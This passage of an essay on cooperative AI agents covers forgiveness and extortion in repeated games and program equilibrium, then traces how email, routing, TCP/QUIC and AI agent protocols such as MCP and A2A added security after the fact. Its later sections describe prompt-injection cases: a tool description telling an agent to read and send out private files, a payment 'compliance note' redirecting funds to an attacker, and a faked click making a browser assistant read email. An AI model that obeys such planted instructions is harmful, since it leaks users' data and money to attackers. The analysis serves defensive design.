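The best-known alternative is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A dealer who defects once against it gets 5 points, but to restore cooperation he must then cooperate while the assistant defects, which gets him 0. He ends up with 5 points over the two rounds, when he would have had 6 by cooperating in both. The threat of retaliation works only if the dealer cares enough about later sales. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Robert Axelrod (1984) calculated that with these scores the next round must count at least two-thirds as much as the current one. Tit for tat also won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, and the file-sharing system BitTorrent later used a similar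 form of reciprocity.

But tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. If a delivery goes astray, the dealer appears to have defected. The assistant retaliates, the dealer retaliates in turn, and the two alternate between scoring 5 and 0, an average of 2.5. A second mistake may restore cooperation, worth 3 each, or lead to constant defection, worth 1 each. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both had tossed coins. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit for tat's performance deteriorates drastically however rare mistakes are. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, checked this by simulation and found that in noisy matches tit for tat scored no better against itself than against a random player.

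A partner can also make such "mistakes" on purpose. One program in Axelrod's first tournament, JOSS, played tit for tat but defected 10% of the time after its partner cooperated. Over 200 rounds against tit for tat it won by 241 points to 236, though steady cooperation would have given each 600. Tit for tat responds only to the last move, so it cannot distinguish JOSS from a partner who intends to cooperate but whose moves are sometimes misreported.

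### How much forgiveness is best

The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. An agent playing generous tit for tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability *g* after its partner defects. If *g* is 0, this is ordinary tit for tat, and if *g* is 1, the agent always cooperates. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made the rule famous in 1992.

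The best value of *g* depends on the partners. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a share *q* of partners always defect and the rest use the same forgiving rule as the assistant. Each honest player's move also goes wrong with a small probability *e*. The assistant's average score per round is then about

(1 − *q*)(3 − *e*/*g*) + *q*(1 − *g*).

The first part covers honest partners. Either side can slip, so a feud starts in about 2*e* of all rounds. In each round of a feud, one side defects and the other cooperates, so they score a total of 5 instead of 6, and each loses half a point on average. The injured side forgives with probability *g*, so a feud lasts 1/*g* rounds on average. The loss per player per round is therefore 2*e* × 1/*g* × ½ = *e*/*g*. This approximation requires *e* to be much smaller than *g*.

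The second part covers the constant defectors. The assistant forgives them a share *g* of the time, scoring 0, and defects the rest of the time, scoring 1, so it averages 1 − *g*.

Raising *g* slightly gains (1 − *q*)*e*/*g*² per unit of increase with honest partners and loses *q* per unit to defectors. The best *g* is where the two are equal, at √((1 − *q*)*e*/*q*), or 1 if that formula gives more than 1. The table uses a mistake rate of 1% and also shows how an assistant performs when tuned for the wrong population.

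| Partners who always defect | Best *g* | Score with *g* = 0.995 | Score with *g* = 0.30 | Score with *g* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 2.88 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 2.69 | 2.74 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 1.90 |

Researchers who assume good faith set *q* to 0 and find that the best rule is to forgive everything. That rule remains the best only while defectors are at least slightly rarer than mistakes. The design-first claim holds up better than this suggests because it also allows a rule that is close to the best. The almost completely forgiving assistant loses less than 2% of the best possible score with 10% defectors, but more than a fifth with 50%.

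So far, these results favor dividing the work. If cheats behave like these constant defectors, cooperation researchers need only one number from the people who study cheating, the share of partners who cheat, just as someone in Simon's building needs only the average temperature of the other rooms. A rough estimate would often be enough, since *g* = 0.30 scores within 0.07 of the best score in all three populations.

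### How the rule changes the share of cheats

A real dealer can adapt to the assistant's rule. Suppose that he is patient and knows *g*. If he defects once and then cooperates, he gets 5 in the first round and an average of 3*g* in the second, since he gets 3 if the assistant forgives him and 0 if it doesn't. Honesty would give him 6 over the two rounds, so he gains by cheating when *g* is above 1/3. The general formula in *Overview of strategies*, part of the documentation for the Axelrod-Python game theory software library, gives the same limit. The dealer does best by cheating every other round when *g* is between 1/3 and 0.6, and every round when it is above 0.6. Against an assistant with *g* = 0.995, constant cheating gets him an average of 4.98 a round.

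With a mistake rate of 1%, a designer who expects fewer than about 8% of partners to cheat will choose a *g* above 1/3. An assistant tuned for 1% cheats therefore gives every patient dealer who knows its rule a reason to cheat, so the share of cheats won't stay at 1%. An assistant tuned for 10% cheats avoids this, because at *g* = 0.30 the best pattern of cheating earns 2.95, slightly less than honesty. In V(*b*, *d*, *q*), the share of attackers *q* depends on the behaviour *b* that the designer is choosing.

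In this example, a designer could remedy the problem by keeping *g* just below 1/3 whatever the measured share of cheats. With 1% cheats, this would lose about 0.013 points a round, less than half a percent. But only a designer who had thought about adaptive dealers would do this, because the danger doesn't show up in records from an honest market. Forgiveness also requires a more patient dealer. At *g* = 0.30, honesty is his best policy only if the next sale matters to him at least 95% as much as this one, compared with two-thirds under tit for tat. A dealer who may soon close his shop could therefore have good reason to be honest under tit for tat but not at *g* = 0.30.

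Axelrod's tournaments are a small historical example. After the first one, he reported that an even more forgiving rule, tit for two tats, would have won. This rule retaliates only after two defections in a row. Everyone who entered the second tournament received this analysis. Some concluded that they should be forgiving, and others that they should exploit forgiving programs. One program, TESTER, defected in the first round as a test. If the partner retaliated, TESTER cooperated and then played tit for tat. Otherwise it soon settled into defecting every other round, which tit for two tats never punishes. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats in the second tournament, and it came 24th.

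TESTER itself came only 46th, because it also provoked retaliation from other programs. Axelrod found that no entrant gained more from exploiting easygoing rules than it lost to retaliation. Exploiters can therefore ruin a forgiving design without doing well themselves, though a contest among 62 volunteers is weak evidence of how often this happens in a market.

The success of tit for tat also depended on its opponents. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues restored the surviving code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, but they concluded that the original field had especially favoured it. They then added every other strategy in their software. According to Knight's online summary, the best program from Axelrod's tournament came 16th in that larger field, and reinforcement learning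 had produced almost all of the top fifteen.

A strict rule can also reduce the number of cheats. Discover's *Forgiveness Math* describes how Nowak and Sigmund filled a simulated population with 100 random strategies that varied in how forgiving they were, and let the successful ones multiply. Constant defection kept taking over. When they added tit for tat, as little as 1% of the population, it survived on the edge of extinction until the defectors had run out of victims, and then spread. After about 300 generations, generous tit for tat had replaced it. Sigmund compared the strict retaliators to a police force that makes cooperation possible and then dies out. The best rule for the final population would have failed in the first one, so a designer has to know which stage a market has reached.

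### Extortion of agents that learn

A dealer may have a better option than occasional cheating if the assistant learns by trial and error. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that let one player fix the relation between the two long-run scores, whatever the other player does. In one of their examples, a dealer would cooperate with these probabilities:

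- 11/13 if both sides cooperated in the last round
- 1/2 if he cooperated and the assistant defected
- 7/26 if he defected and the assistant cooperated
- 0 if both defected

The dealer's score then exceeds 1 by three times as much as the assistant's does, so any gain for the assistant brings the dealer a gain three times as large. The assistant scores highest by cooperating every time, which earns it 1.91 and the dealer 3.73, even though the dealer cheats in four rounds out of eleven. If it always defects instead, both score 1.

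Press and Dyson simulated partners that changed their strategy in small steps to raise their own score, without considering what the extortioner was doing. In every run they tried, the partner eventually gave in completely. An AI agent fits this description well if a developer trains it against a fixed opponent and rewards only the agent's own score. An agent that understands the situation could refuse and accept a worse result in the hope that the extortioner relents, but this fails if the extortioner has left a fixed program in charge.

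An assistant that plays tit for tat does not give in to the extortioner, but it gains nothing from trade either. Tit for tat forces the two scores to be equal, while the extortioner forces its own gain above 1 to be three times its partner's, so the only possible result is 1 each. Low exploitability is therefore not enough to make a good cooperative agent.

Extortion does poorly when extortioners often meet each other, because two of them also get 1 each. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies can replace uncooperative ones of this type in all but the smallest populations. That is reassuring for a society of similar agents, but less so for a market in which dealers' agents deal only with buyers' agents. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's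 dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When play went on long enough and the subjects knew they faced a computer, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one. More than half of the extortionate players finished with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

### Agents that can read each other's code

In all these games a player has to judge its partner by past behaviour, but a program could instead read its partner's code before acting. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's text. His program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who switches to a different program meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason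 to change. Tennenholtz also proved that, in games generally, programs can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as it gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it down to.

The weakness of his program is that it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of the two programs makes them defect against each other. Equally honest agents written by two different companies would therefore never cooperate.

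*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) solved this with programs that look for mathematical proofs. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It is unexploitable in the strict sense that it never cooperates with a partner that defects, provided its proof system is sound. When two FairBots meet, the problem seems circular because each one's choice depends on the other's, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that both cooperate. Let *P* be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate.

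1. If a proof of *P* exists, each FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes *P* true.
2. The proof system can establish step 1 by examining the code.
3. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.
4. So a proof of *P* exists, both programs find it, and they cooperate.

This works even if two programmers wrote their FairBots in different languages. It is also the best case in game theory for the design-first claim. In a mixture of FairBots and constant defectors, a FairBot scores 3 against another FairBot and 1 against a defector, the most any rule could get from either without exploiting honest partners. The same rule is therefore best at every value of *q*, and a dealer gains nothing by cheating.

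Barasz and colleagues preferred a second program, PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a constant defector. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but exploits programs that cooperate unconditionally. They defend this by noting that many things in the world, such as a cold virus, count as unconditional cooperators, and nobody feels obliged to cooperate with them in return. For Cooperative AI, FairBot seems the better model. An unconditional cooperator may be somebody's naive but honest assistant, and exploiting it produces a total of 5 points, compared with 6 for cooperating.

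The paper acknowledges that this setting is artificial. It requires a perfectly reliable exchange of code, and the search for proofs might take impossibly long. In the washing-machine case, the dealer could show an honest program and run a different one. The assistant's code might also reveal that its owner will pay £400. The proofs also concern short programs with an exact logical form, while a language model consists of billions of learned numbers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) brings program equilibrium into multi-agent learning, but its derivation of FairBot's cooperation relies on the same kind of formal proof. Until agents can verify each other in some comparable way, designers still face the trade-offs of the repeated game.

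### Honest partners who disagree about fairness

Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, bargaining usually has several. In the original sale, splitting the gain equally gave a price of £345 for delivery on Saturday. The dealer might reply that he should keep the £30 saving because it comes from his van. The owner would then gain £40, as on Thursday, and pay £360. Both principles are defensible and neither side has lied, but the sale falls through if each agent insists on its own principle.

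*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied such cases. In its simplest game, two players score 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. The first option gives a larger total, but the second is more equal. The researchers trained agents separately with methods that reliably produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. When agents with different ideas of fairness met, cooperation fell sharply. Some agents mistook their partner's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

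Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept any principle on a list and try another when a partner resists the first. In the simple game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no principle in common. But this flexibility also makes them exploitable, because an agent that accepts either principle always follows the one a stubborn partner prefers. If dealers learn that assistants will accept £345 or £360, they will program their own agents to accept only £360.

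This trade-off arises without any attacker in the usual sense. A dealer who insists on £360 tells no lies and breaks no rules, so an identity check or a filter has nothing to detect. Deciding how far to give way is part of the agent's cooperative behaviour, and designers cannot leave it to an outside safeguard.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that players recognise each other and remember what happened, as Axelrod openly states. A dealer who can return under a new name each month can cheat a tit-for-tat player every time, because tit for tat always begins by cooperating. Someone other than the game theorists therefore has to provide lasting identities, and engineers can do some of that work separately.

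The scores also stay the same from round to round, whereas a real dealer could be honest over twenty washing machines and then cheat on an order for a whole building. A buyer following tit for tat would respond to that large loss with only one small punishment.

Stastny and colleagues also assume that each agent knows what every outcome is worth to the other. An assistant that has to ask the dealer can be misled by a false answer, such as the £398, and may then mistake a greedy dealer for one with an unusual idea of fairness.

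The largest omission is that a partner may be able to change the agent's strategy. In a game, the dealer can choose only between the moves that the rules allow, and he cannot change how the assistant plays. A dealer who hides an instruction in a product page may be able to. In the worked example, the assistant's *g* would become 1 toward him and stay at 0.30 toward everyone else. The calculation of the best *g* would still be correct, but it would no longer describe the agent doing the buying.

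## Protocols that trusted their users: email, internet routing, congestion control and AI agent connections

Game theory's models leave out what happens to a trusting rule once millions of people depend on it. The history of the internet provides some of the missing evidence. Its designers mostly assumed that users would act in good faith when they wrote its protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, and engineers have spent about forty years adding protections.

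*The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) lists the designers' seven goals in order of importance. David Clark had led much of the work, which the US defence research agency paid for. The first goal was that communication should continue when networks or gateways (the machines that link networks) fail. Distributed management and easy attachment of new computers ranked lower, and accountability, meaning a record of who uses which resources, came last. Clark explained this order by the military setting, since an army at war cares more about finding working equipment than about tracking its use. He thought that designers of a commercial network would have swapped the first and last goals.

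In a 2013 commentary, Clark noticed that his list omits security. The original passage on surviving failures contains no hint that somebody might cause them on purpose, and he found it hard to reconstruct why. When he drew up requirements for a new architecture around 2008, he put security first. The original designers had prepared for what Anderson and Needham call Murphy's computer. They expected equipment to fail and wanted other people's networks to join easily, but their goals did not account for someone joining in order to cheat.

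### Email

*Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) specified the method mail servers still use to pass messages to each other. The sending server gives a return address, then the recipients, then the text. The original protocol gives the receiving server no way to check the return address, so the washing-machine dealer could write to the assistant's owner under the bank's name. Many servers also forwarded mail for anyone who asked, as a courtesy when connections were unreliable.

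Spammers used both features. Sending a million messages costs almost nothing, so a spammer can profit even if hardly anyone replies, and a false address hides the sender from complaints. The security company Kaspersky classed a little under half of all email in 2024 as spam. Most people see little of it because their mail providers filter it out. These filters are outside safeguards in the sense used here, and they have kept email usable without any change to the protocol.

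Filters work better if they know who sent a message, and engineers eventually added three ways to find out:

- With SPF (2006), the owner of a domain such as bank.example publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM (2007), the sending server signs each message, and the domain's owner publishes the key for checking the signature.
- With DMARC (2012), the owner tells receiving servers what to do if neither check succeeds for the domain that the reader sees in the "From" line.

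The earliest of these came 24 years after Postel's specification, and the combination harmed honest users. A mailing list typically adds a footer to a member's message and sends it to everyone else. The footer breaks the DKIM signature, and the list's server isn't on the SPF list of the member's domain. In April 2014 Yahoo used DMARC to ask other providers to reject mail that failed both checks. Messages that Yahoo users sent to mailing lists then bounced, and some list programs responded by unsubscribing the intended recipients. Many lists now replace the author's address with their own. In the earlier notation, V(*b\**, *d*, 0) was lower than V(*b\**, 0, 0), because the protection blocked a cooperative use of email that depended on the same openness as forgery.

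Adoption was slow until large providers insisted. From February 2024 Google and Yahoo required all three measures from bulk senders, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. Google reported that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by 65%. But EasyDMARC, a company that sells DMARC services, found in 2025 that only about half of 1.8 million leading email domains had a DMARC record, and that fewer than one in ten had a policy of rejecting mail that failed authentication.

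All three measures identify a domain but don't show whether its owner is honest, so a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate it. Authentication does give filters a lasting name to which they can attach a reputation. The repeated games in the previous section assumed that such a name existed.

### Routing between networks

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which find routes to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), first published in 1989. Each network announces which blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and its neighbours pass the announcements on. In the original design, a router cannot verify an announcement. If two announcements overlap, it follows the one for the smaller block, on the theory that a more specific announcement is based on better information.

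On 25 April 1997 a small American provider, known by its network number AS7007, mistakenly announced that it was the origin of a large part of the internet's addresses. It had also split them into small blocks, so other routers used its routes instead of the genuine ones and sent it traffic it could not deliver. False routes kept circulating after its engineers unplugged the router.

The best-known later case began in February 2008, when the Pakistani government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a false route to 256 of YouTube's addresses. The company intended the route only for use inside Pakistan, but the announcement reached its provider in Hong Kong, which passed it on to the rest of the world. Routers prefer routes to smaller blocks of addresses, and YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024, so they chose Pakistan Telecom's route. YouTube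 disappeared from much of the internet for about two hours.

Engineers' main response is route-origin validation, which became a standard in 2013. The holder of an address block signs a statement that names the network allowed to announce it and the smallest permitted block. Routers elsewhere discard announcements that contradict the statement. This would have stopped both false routes wherever the holder had signed and the router checked. BGP stays the same and honest networks lose little, though an operator who signs the wrong statement can cut off its own customers. In May 2024, the share of IPv4 routes covered by signed statements passed half.

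Origin validation is much better against accidents than against attackers. It checks only which network is at the end of the announced path, and an attacker can write the rightful network's number there. In August 2022 attackers announced a false route to a server of Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service hosted by Amazon, naming Amazon as the origin, and stole about $235,000 from users. Preventing this requires checking the whole path. BGPsec, a standard available since 2017, does this by having every network on the path add a signature, but almost nobody uses it. It protects a route only if all the networks along it take part, so early adopters pay for equipment and gain nothing. A lighter scheme, in which networks publish lists of their providers so that others can spot implausible paths, is still at an early stage.

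### Congestion control

Of all the internet's parts, congestion control most resembles the problems studied in Cooperative AI, because many independent parties share a limited resource. TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, divides data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. In October 1986 the internet suffered the first of several collapses, in which computers kept resending lost packets into networks that were already full. Van Jacobson, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, responded with rules that TCP still broadly follows. A sender speeds up as acknowledgements arrive and slows down when packets go missing. The network doesn't enforce these rules, so sharing depends on senders following them voluntarily.

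Savage, Cardwell and colleagues (1999), in *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver*, asked how far a selfish participant could exploit this. In Savage and colleagues' analysis, a web server could easily send too fast but has little reason to. Its visitors would like faster pages, but they seem to have no opportunity to cheat, since they only receive. The researchers found three ways for them to do so:

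- A receiver can acknowledge one packet in several pieces. At the start of a connection the sender raises its limit by up to a full packet for each acknowledgement, so three pieces raise it three times as fast.
- It can repeat an acknowledgement. The sender treats each repeat as a sign that another packet has left the network, and sends one more.
- It can acknowledge packets before they arrive. This hides losses, so the sender never slows down, but the receiver also never gets the lost data again.

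Changing fewer than 75 lines of Linux code was enough to carry out these attacks. The modified computer could then fetch most web pages in two round trips. The attacks worked against every popular operating system of the time, although two systems were immune to one attack each. The flaw was in the specification, so software that followed it correctly was vulnerable.

The repairs placed almost no burden on honest users. A sender can defeat split acknowledgements by counting the bytes acknowledged instead of the number of messages. For the other lies, Savage and colleagues proposed that each packet carry a random number and that the receiver return the running sum. A receiver that missed a packet has to guess its number. One random bit per packet is enough in the long run, since a receiver that hides ten separate losses has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right every time. With this change,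 lying can only slow the receiver's own download, so the same cooperative rule is best whatever the share of cheats, as with FairBot.

Savage and colleagues also recognized that the random numbers might not be widely adopted, because the receiver's software has to return the sum, and a selfish receiver won't install an option that limits its own speed. Navarre and Bonaventure (2025), in *MAY is not enough! QUIC servers SHOULD skip packet numbers*, report that the proposed extensions were never added to TCP. Counting bytes was more successful because a sender can do it alone, and the 2009 congestion-control standard recommends it as protection against split acknowledgements.

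Receivers could still send early acknowledgements, and researchers soon found that these could do more harm in the hands of an attacker who wanted to flood the network than in those of a selfish receiver who wanted the data. In *Misbehaving TCP Receivers Can Cause Internet-Wide Congestion Collapse* (2005), Sherwood and colleagues calculated that sending false acknowledgements to many servers at once could multiply an attacker's own bandwidth by up to 30 million.

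The designers of QUIC, a newer protocol that is increasingly replacing TCP, knew about the attack and had an easy defence. QUIC gives every packet a new number, and a sender can skip some numbers. If a receiver acknowledges a skipped number, the sender can tell that the acknowledgement is false and close the connection. But the working group could not agree to require this, so under the 2021 standard an endpoint "MAY" skip numbers but does not have to.

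Navarre and Bonaventure tested 16 QUIC server programs and found that 11 did not skip packet numbers, including those of Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba and Mozilla. They put a dishonest client behind a link that could carry 5 million bits per second. Microsoft's program sent it up to 1.5 billion bits per second before closing the connection about two seconds into the attack. An outside safeguard such as a firewall would have trouble detecting this, because it can't read QUIC's acknowledgements, which are encrypted to protect against eavesdroppers, and the dishonest client's traffic looked normal in volume.

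According to Cloudflare's *Defending QUIC from acknowledgement-based DDoS attacks* (2025), the company repaired all its servers about five weeks after the first warning and found no sign that anyone had used the flaw. The repair skips some packet numbers, which also prompts honest receivers to answer sooner and can affect ordinary performance, so Cloudflare skips numbers less often per packet when a connection is fast. Navarre and Bonaventure's slides, *MAY is not enough! QUIC servers SHOULD skip PN*, list five of the 11 programs as repaired and two as in progress. Microsoft had not answered, and the maintainers of the other three knew about the problem but did not plan to fix it yet.

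The maintainers' choice was partly defensible. More than two decades after Savage and colleagues' paper, the internet had not collapsed from false acknowledgements. The most likely reason is that nearly everyone uses the TCP that comes with their operating system, whose makers gain nothing by cheating, so the share of cheats has stayed close to zero. AI agents won't have this protection, because a dealer can change how his agent bargains by rewriting a paragraph of its instructions.

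### Encryption as a successful retrofit

TCP also provided no secrecy, but a protection added later has worked very well. In 1995 Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, released SSL, which encrypts data before passing it to TCP. TCP delivers a stream of bytes in order regardless of what they mean, so it carries encrypted pages exactly as it carries plain ones. The network needed no new equipment, and a website could switch without waiting for any other site. This fits Parnas's criterion, since everything about secrecy sits behind a narrow interface.

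Web encryption still took a long time to spread. Sites originally had to buy a certificate, a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular site, and accept extra delay at the start of each connection. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, began giving certificates away in late 2015, and in 2018 Chrome started to mark all unencrypted pages as "Not secure". By Google's figures, encrypted pages rose from 30–45% of Chrome's page loads in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and the share has since levelled off.

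The cryptography needed many repairs, including one for the padding flaw in TLS. Encryption also doesn't cover TCP's acknowledgements, so a receiver can still send false ones over an encrypted connection. And certificates depend on the routing system. An issuer typically checks that an applicant controls a site by contacting the site over the internet, and a false route can lead the issuer to the attacker instead. The thieves at Celer Bridge got a valid certificate for the server they were impersonating, so their victims' browsers showed nothing wrong. Layering had separated secrecy from delivery, but secrecy still depended on honest routing for about thirty years. Since 2025, industry rules have required issuers to make the check from several places on the internet, which a local false route is less likely to fool.

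### Did trusting designs win because they were trusting?

Defenders of the early designers can reply that a protocol's security is useless if nobody adopts it. Email, BGP and TCP were simple enough for a small team to program and open enough for anyone to join. If the designers had required signatures and identity checks in 1982, people might have adopted something else. V(*b*, *d*, *q*) measures the gain of the parties who take part, so a designer should multiply it by the number who would take part. A trusting rule with a hundred million users can do more good than a better-protected one with ten thousand, even after subtracting the losses from fraud.

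Some stricter rivals did lose. From 1988, X.400, the telephone companies' email standard, included signatures that proved a message's origin, and simple internet mail beat it easily. But X.400 also had long, awkward addresses and expensive software, so its defeat is weak evidence against signatures. SET, a card payment system that Visa and Mastercard launched in the mid-1990s, is better evidence because its security measures themselves put a burden on customers. It kept card numbers hidden even from the shop, but every customer had to obtain a certificate and install special software. Shops preferred to encrypt the card number with SSL and trust each other's staff, and the card companies absorbed much of the loss from fraud.

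Other strict designs were widely adopted, however. In 1995 Tatu Ylönen, a researcher in Finland, wrote SSH after an attacker collected passwords on his university's network. It replaced older login programs, which sent passwords unencrypted, because it worked in nearly the same way for the user. SSH is less strict the first time a user connects to a computer, when it normally asks them to accept whatever key that computer presents. The transport protocol QUIC also spread despite requiring encryption, partly because it made connections faster.

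What seems to matter is who has to do the work and whether they gain before everyone else has joined.

| Protection | Who has to act | When it starts to help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting bytes in TCP | Sender | At once | Recommended in the standard |
| Random numbers in TCP | Sender and receiver | Once the receiver also agrees | Never adopted |
| Encrypted web pages | Website and browser | At once for that site's visitors | Over 95% of Chrome's page loads |
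| DMARC | Domain owner and mail provider | Once large providers check | Spread after those providers demanded it |
| Route-origin validation | Address holder and other networks | Gradually, as more networks check | Signed statements for over half of routes |
| BGPsec | Every network on a path | Once the whole path takes part | Hardly used |

Seven or eight cases chosen for their fame can't establish a law, and the table leaves out the price of equipment, which counted against BGPsec in particular. The table does weaken the claim that designers had to choose between openness and protection. They could have kept identity checks optional at first while leaving a place for them in the protocol. QUIC shows the value of leaving such room. A server can repair it alone because QUIC's packet numbers can have gaps, whereas TCP numbers bytes in one continuous sequence and has no equally simple fix.

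The adoption argument supports releasing a simple protocol early, but it gives much less support to designing one without a threat model, because someone has to foresee roughly what a later protection will need. The trade-off also harmed people who had no say in it, such as YouTube's visitors in 2008.

### Protocols for AI agents

AI developers are now making these choices for agents. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) warns that networks of agents from different organisations could repeat the early internet's mistake of putting connection before security. It asks the field to pause large-scale deployment until basic protections exist. The adoption argument applies here too, since others might set the standards while cautious developers pause.

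The most important agent protocol so far is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic published in November 2024. It gives an AI application a standard way to find and use tools offered by other programs, called MCP servers. The dealer might run a server with a tool for looking up delivery days. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that Anthropic first designed MCP for one application talking to a server on the same computer. Trusting the server was reasonable in that setup because the user had installed both.

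Once people used MCP to reach servers across the internet, that reasoning no longer held, and the maintainers added controls on who may use what:

- In March 2025, according to the change list in Model Context Protocol (2025), they added a framework for authorization based on OAuth, a standard way to let a program act on someone's account without learning the password.
- In June 2025 they required applications to state which server an access token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain a token meant for another, as Model Context Protocol records.
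- In July 2026 they tightened several rules about which authorization server a credential belongs to.

One of the July changes closely resembles Lowe's repair of the Needham-Schroeder protocol. An MCP application may deal with many servers and several authorization services, and a dishonest one can try to get it to deliver a code that an honest service issued. In the remedy described by Model Context Protocol (2026), the reply includes the name of the service that issued it, and the application checks that name. But the name is only recommended ("SHOULD"), and an application must check it only if it is there. To give existing services time to adapt, the maintainers plan to wait until a future version before making applications reject replies without a name.

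MCP therefore got in four months what email took 24 years to get. That speed is encouraging, but authorization was optional when it was added in March 2025, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still calls it "OPTIONAL". In May 2026 Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet and reported that 40.55% of them, about 3,200, offered tools without authentication. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), published by a security company, cites the study and points out that such a server fully complies with the specification. Some of these servers may be open on purpose, as a public timetable would be, so 40.55% is an upper limit on the share left open through carelessness. Requirements don't guarantee compliance either. WorkOS (2026), from a company that sells login systems, says the June 2025 rule on tokens was "still widely omitted" more than a year later.

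Google announced its Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. A2A covers communication between agents, not an agent's use of tools. Its designers expected agents from different companies to meet, and they included authentication from the start. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how callers must identify themselves, which they do through established web methods. Version 0.3, in July 2025, added a way to sign the card so that others can detect a forgery, but left signing optional. MCP had to add authentication later, and both protocols leave much of its use to whoever runs the server.

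Authentication does not solve a larger problem in both protocols, which is that agents choose tools and partners by reading descriptions in ordinary language, and those descriptions can contain malicious instructions. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool that seemed to add two numbers. Its description also told the agent to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents along with the numbers. The user saw only a request to add. A server can also show a harmless description when the user approves a tool and replace it later.

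*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) examines how far such problems lie in the protocols and how far in the models. It covers three systems that agents use to buy services: Google's payment protocol AP2, Fetch.ai's uAgents and the Coralos server. Louck found 33 flaws that an attacker can exploit whatever model the agent uses. In the largest group, with 13 flaws, the system has some form of authentication but doesn't enforce what each caller may do.

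One of the flaws illustrates Qi and colleagues' point about accidents and attackers. A payment system checks that a payment is still unspent and records it as spent a moment later. If two processes handle two requests at once, both can pass the check before either records the payment as spent. With a gap of a tenth of a millisecond, the money went out twice in 30% of Louck's trials. When Louck synchronised the requests, it went out twice every time.

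Louck also built a program that inspects the traffic between the agents and the commerce system. Without changes to the systems themselves, it stopped four of the five kinds of protocol flaw in the traffic that passed through it. It could only warn about the fifth, in which passwords leak into places like server logs. This is good evidence for the claim about outside safeguards where messages have an exact format, though Louck tested the program against a list of known attacks, and a real attacker would look for others.

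Poisoned descriptions are outside the program's scope. In one of Louck's examples, a payment service's description includes a "compliance note" with instructions for agents to send the money to the attacker's account. The marketplace delivered the note every time, and the share of agents that obeyed ranged from none to all, depending on the model. A list of approved accounts would prevent this theft whatever the model did. It would also stop the assistant from paying an honest dealer it had just found, a problem like the one DMARC caused for mailing lists.

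The same trust appears outside the two protocols. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but did not check that the click came from the user. Another browser extension could fake a click with six lines of code and have the assistant read the user's email.

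By late 2026, stricter rules would have disrupted one kind of connection more than the other. MCP already has thousands of servers, and its July 2026 revision broke compatibility with earlier versions in several places. The maintainers don't want to repeat that and have promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. This helps honest developers but also delays the removal of unsafe features.

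Connections between different organisations' agents are much less established. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, consulted marketplaces, insurers, banks and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately built systems of connected agents. None had yet linked agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. The report also warns that a connection to an agent on the open web may have no governance. The designers of A2A could still make signed cards compulsory without disrupting many existing users. By the time email's engineers agreed on how to authenticate a sender, making authentication compulsory would have disrupted many.

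## Online platforms built for good faith: Usenet, eBay, BitTorrent and Wikipedia

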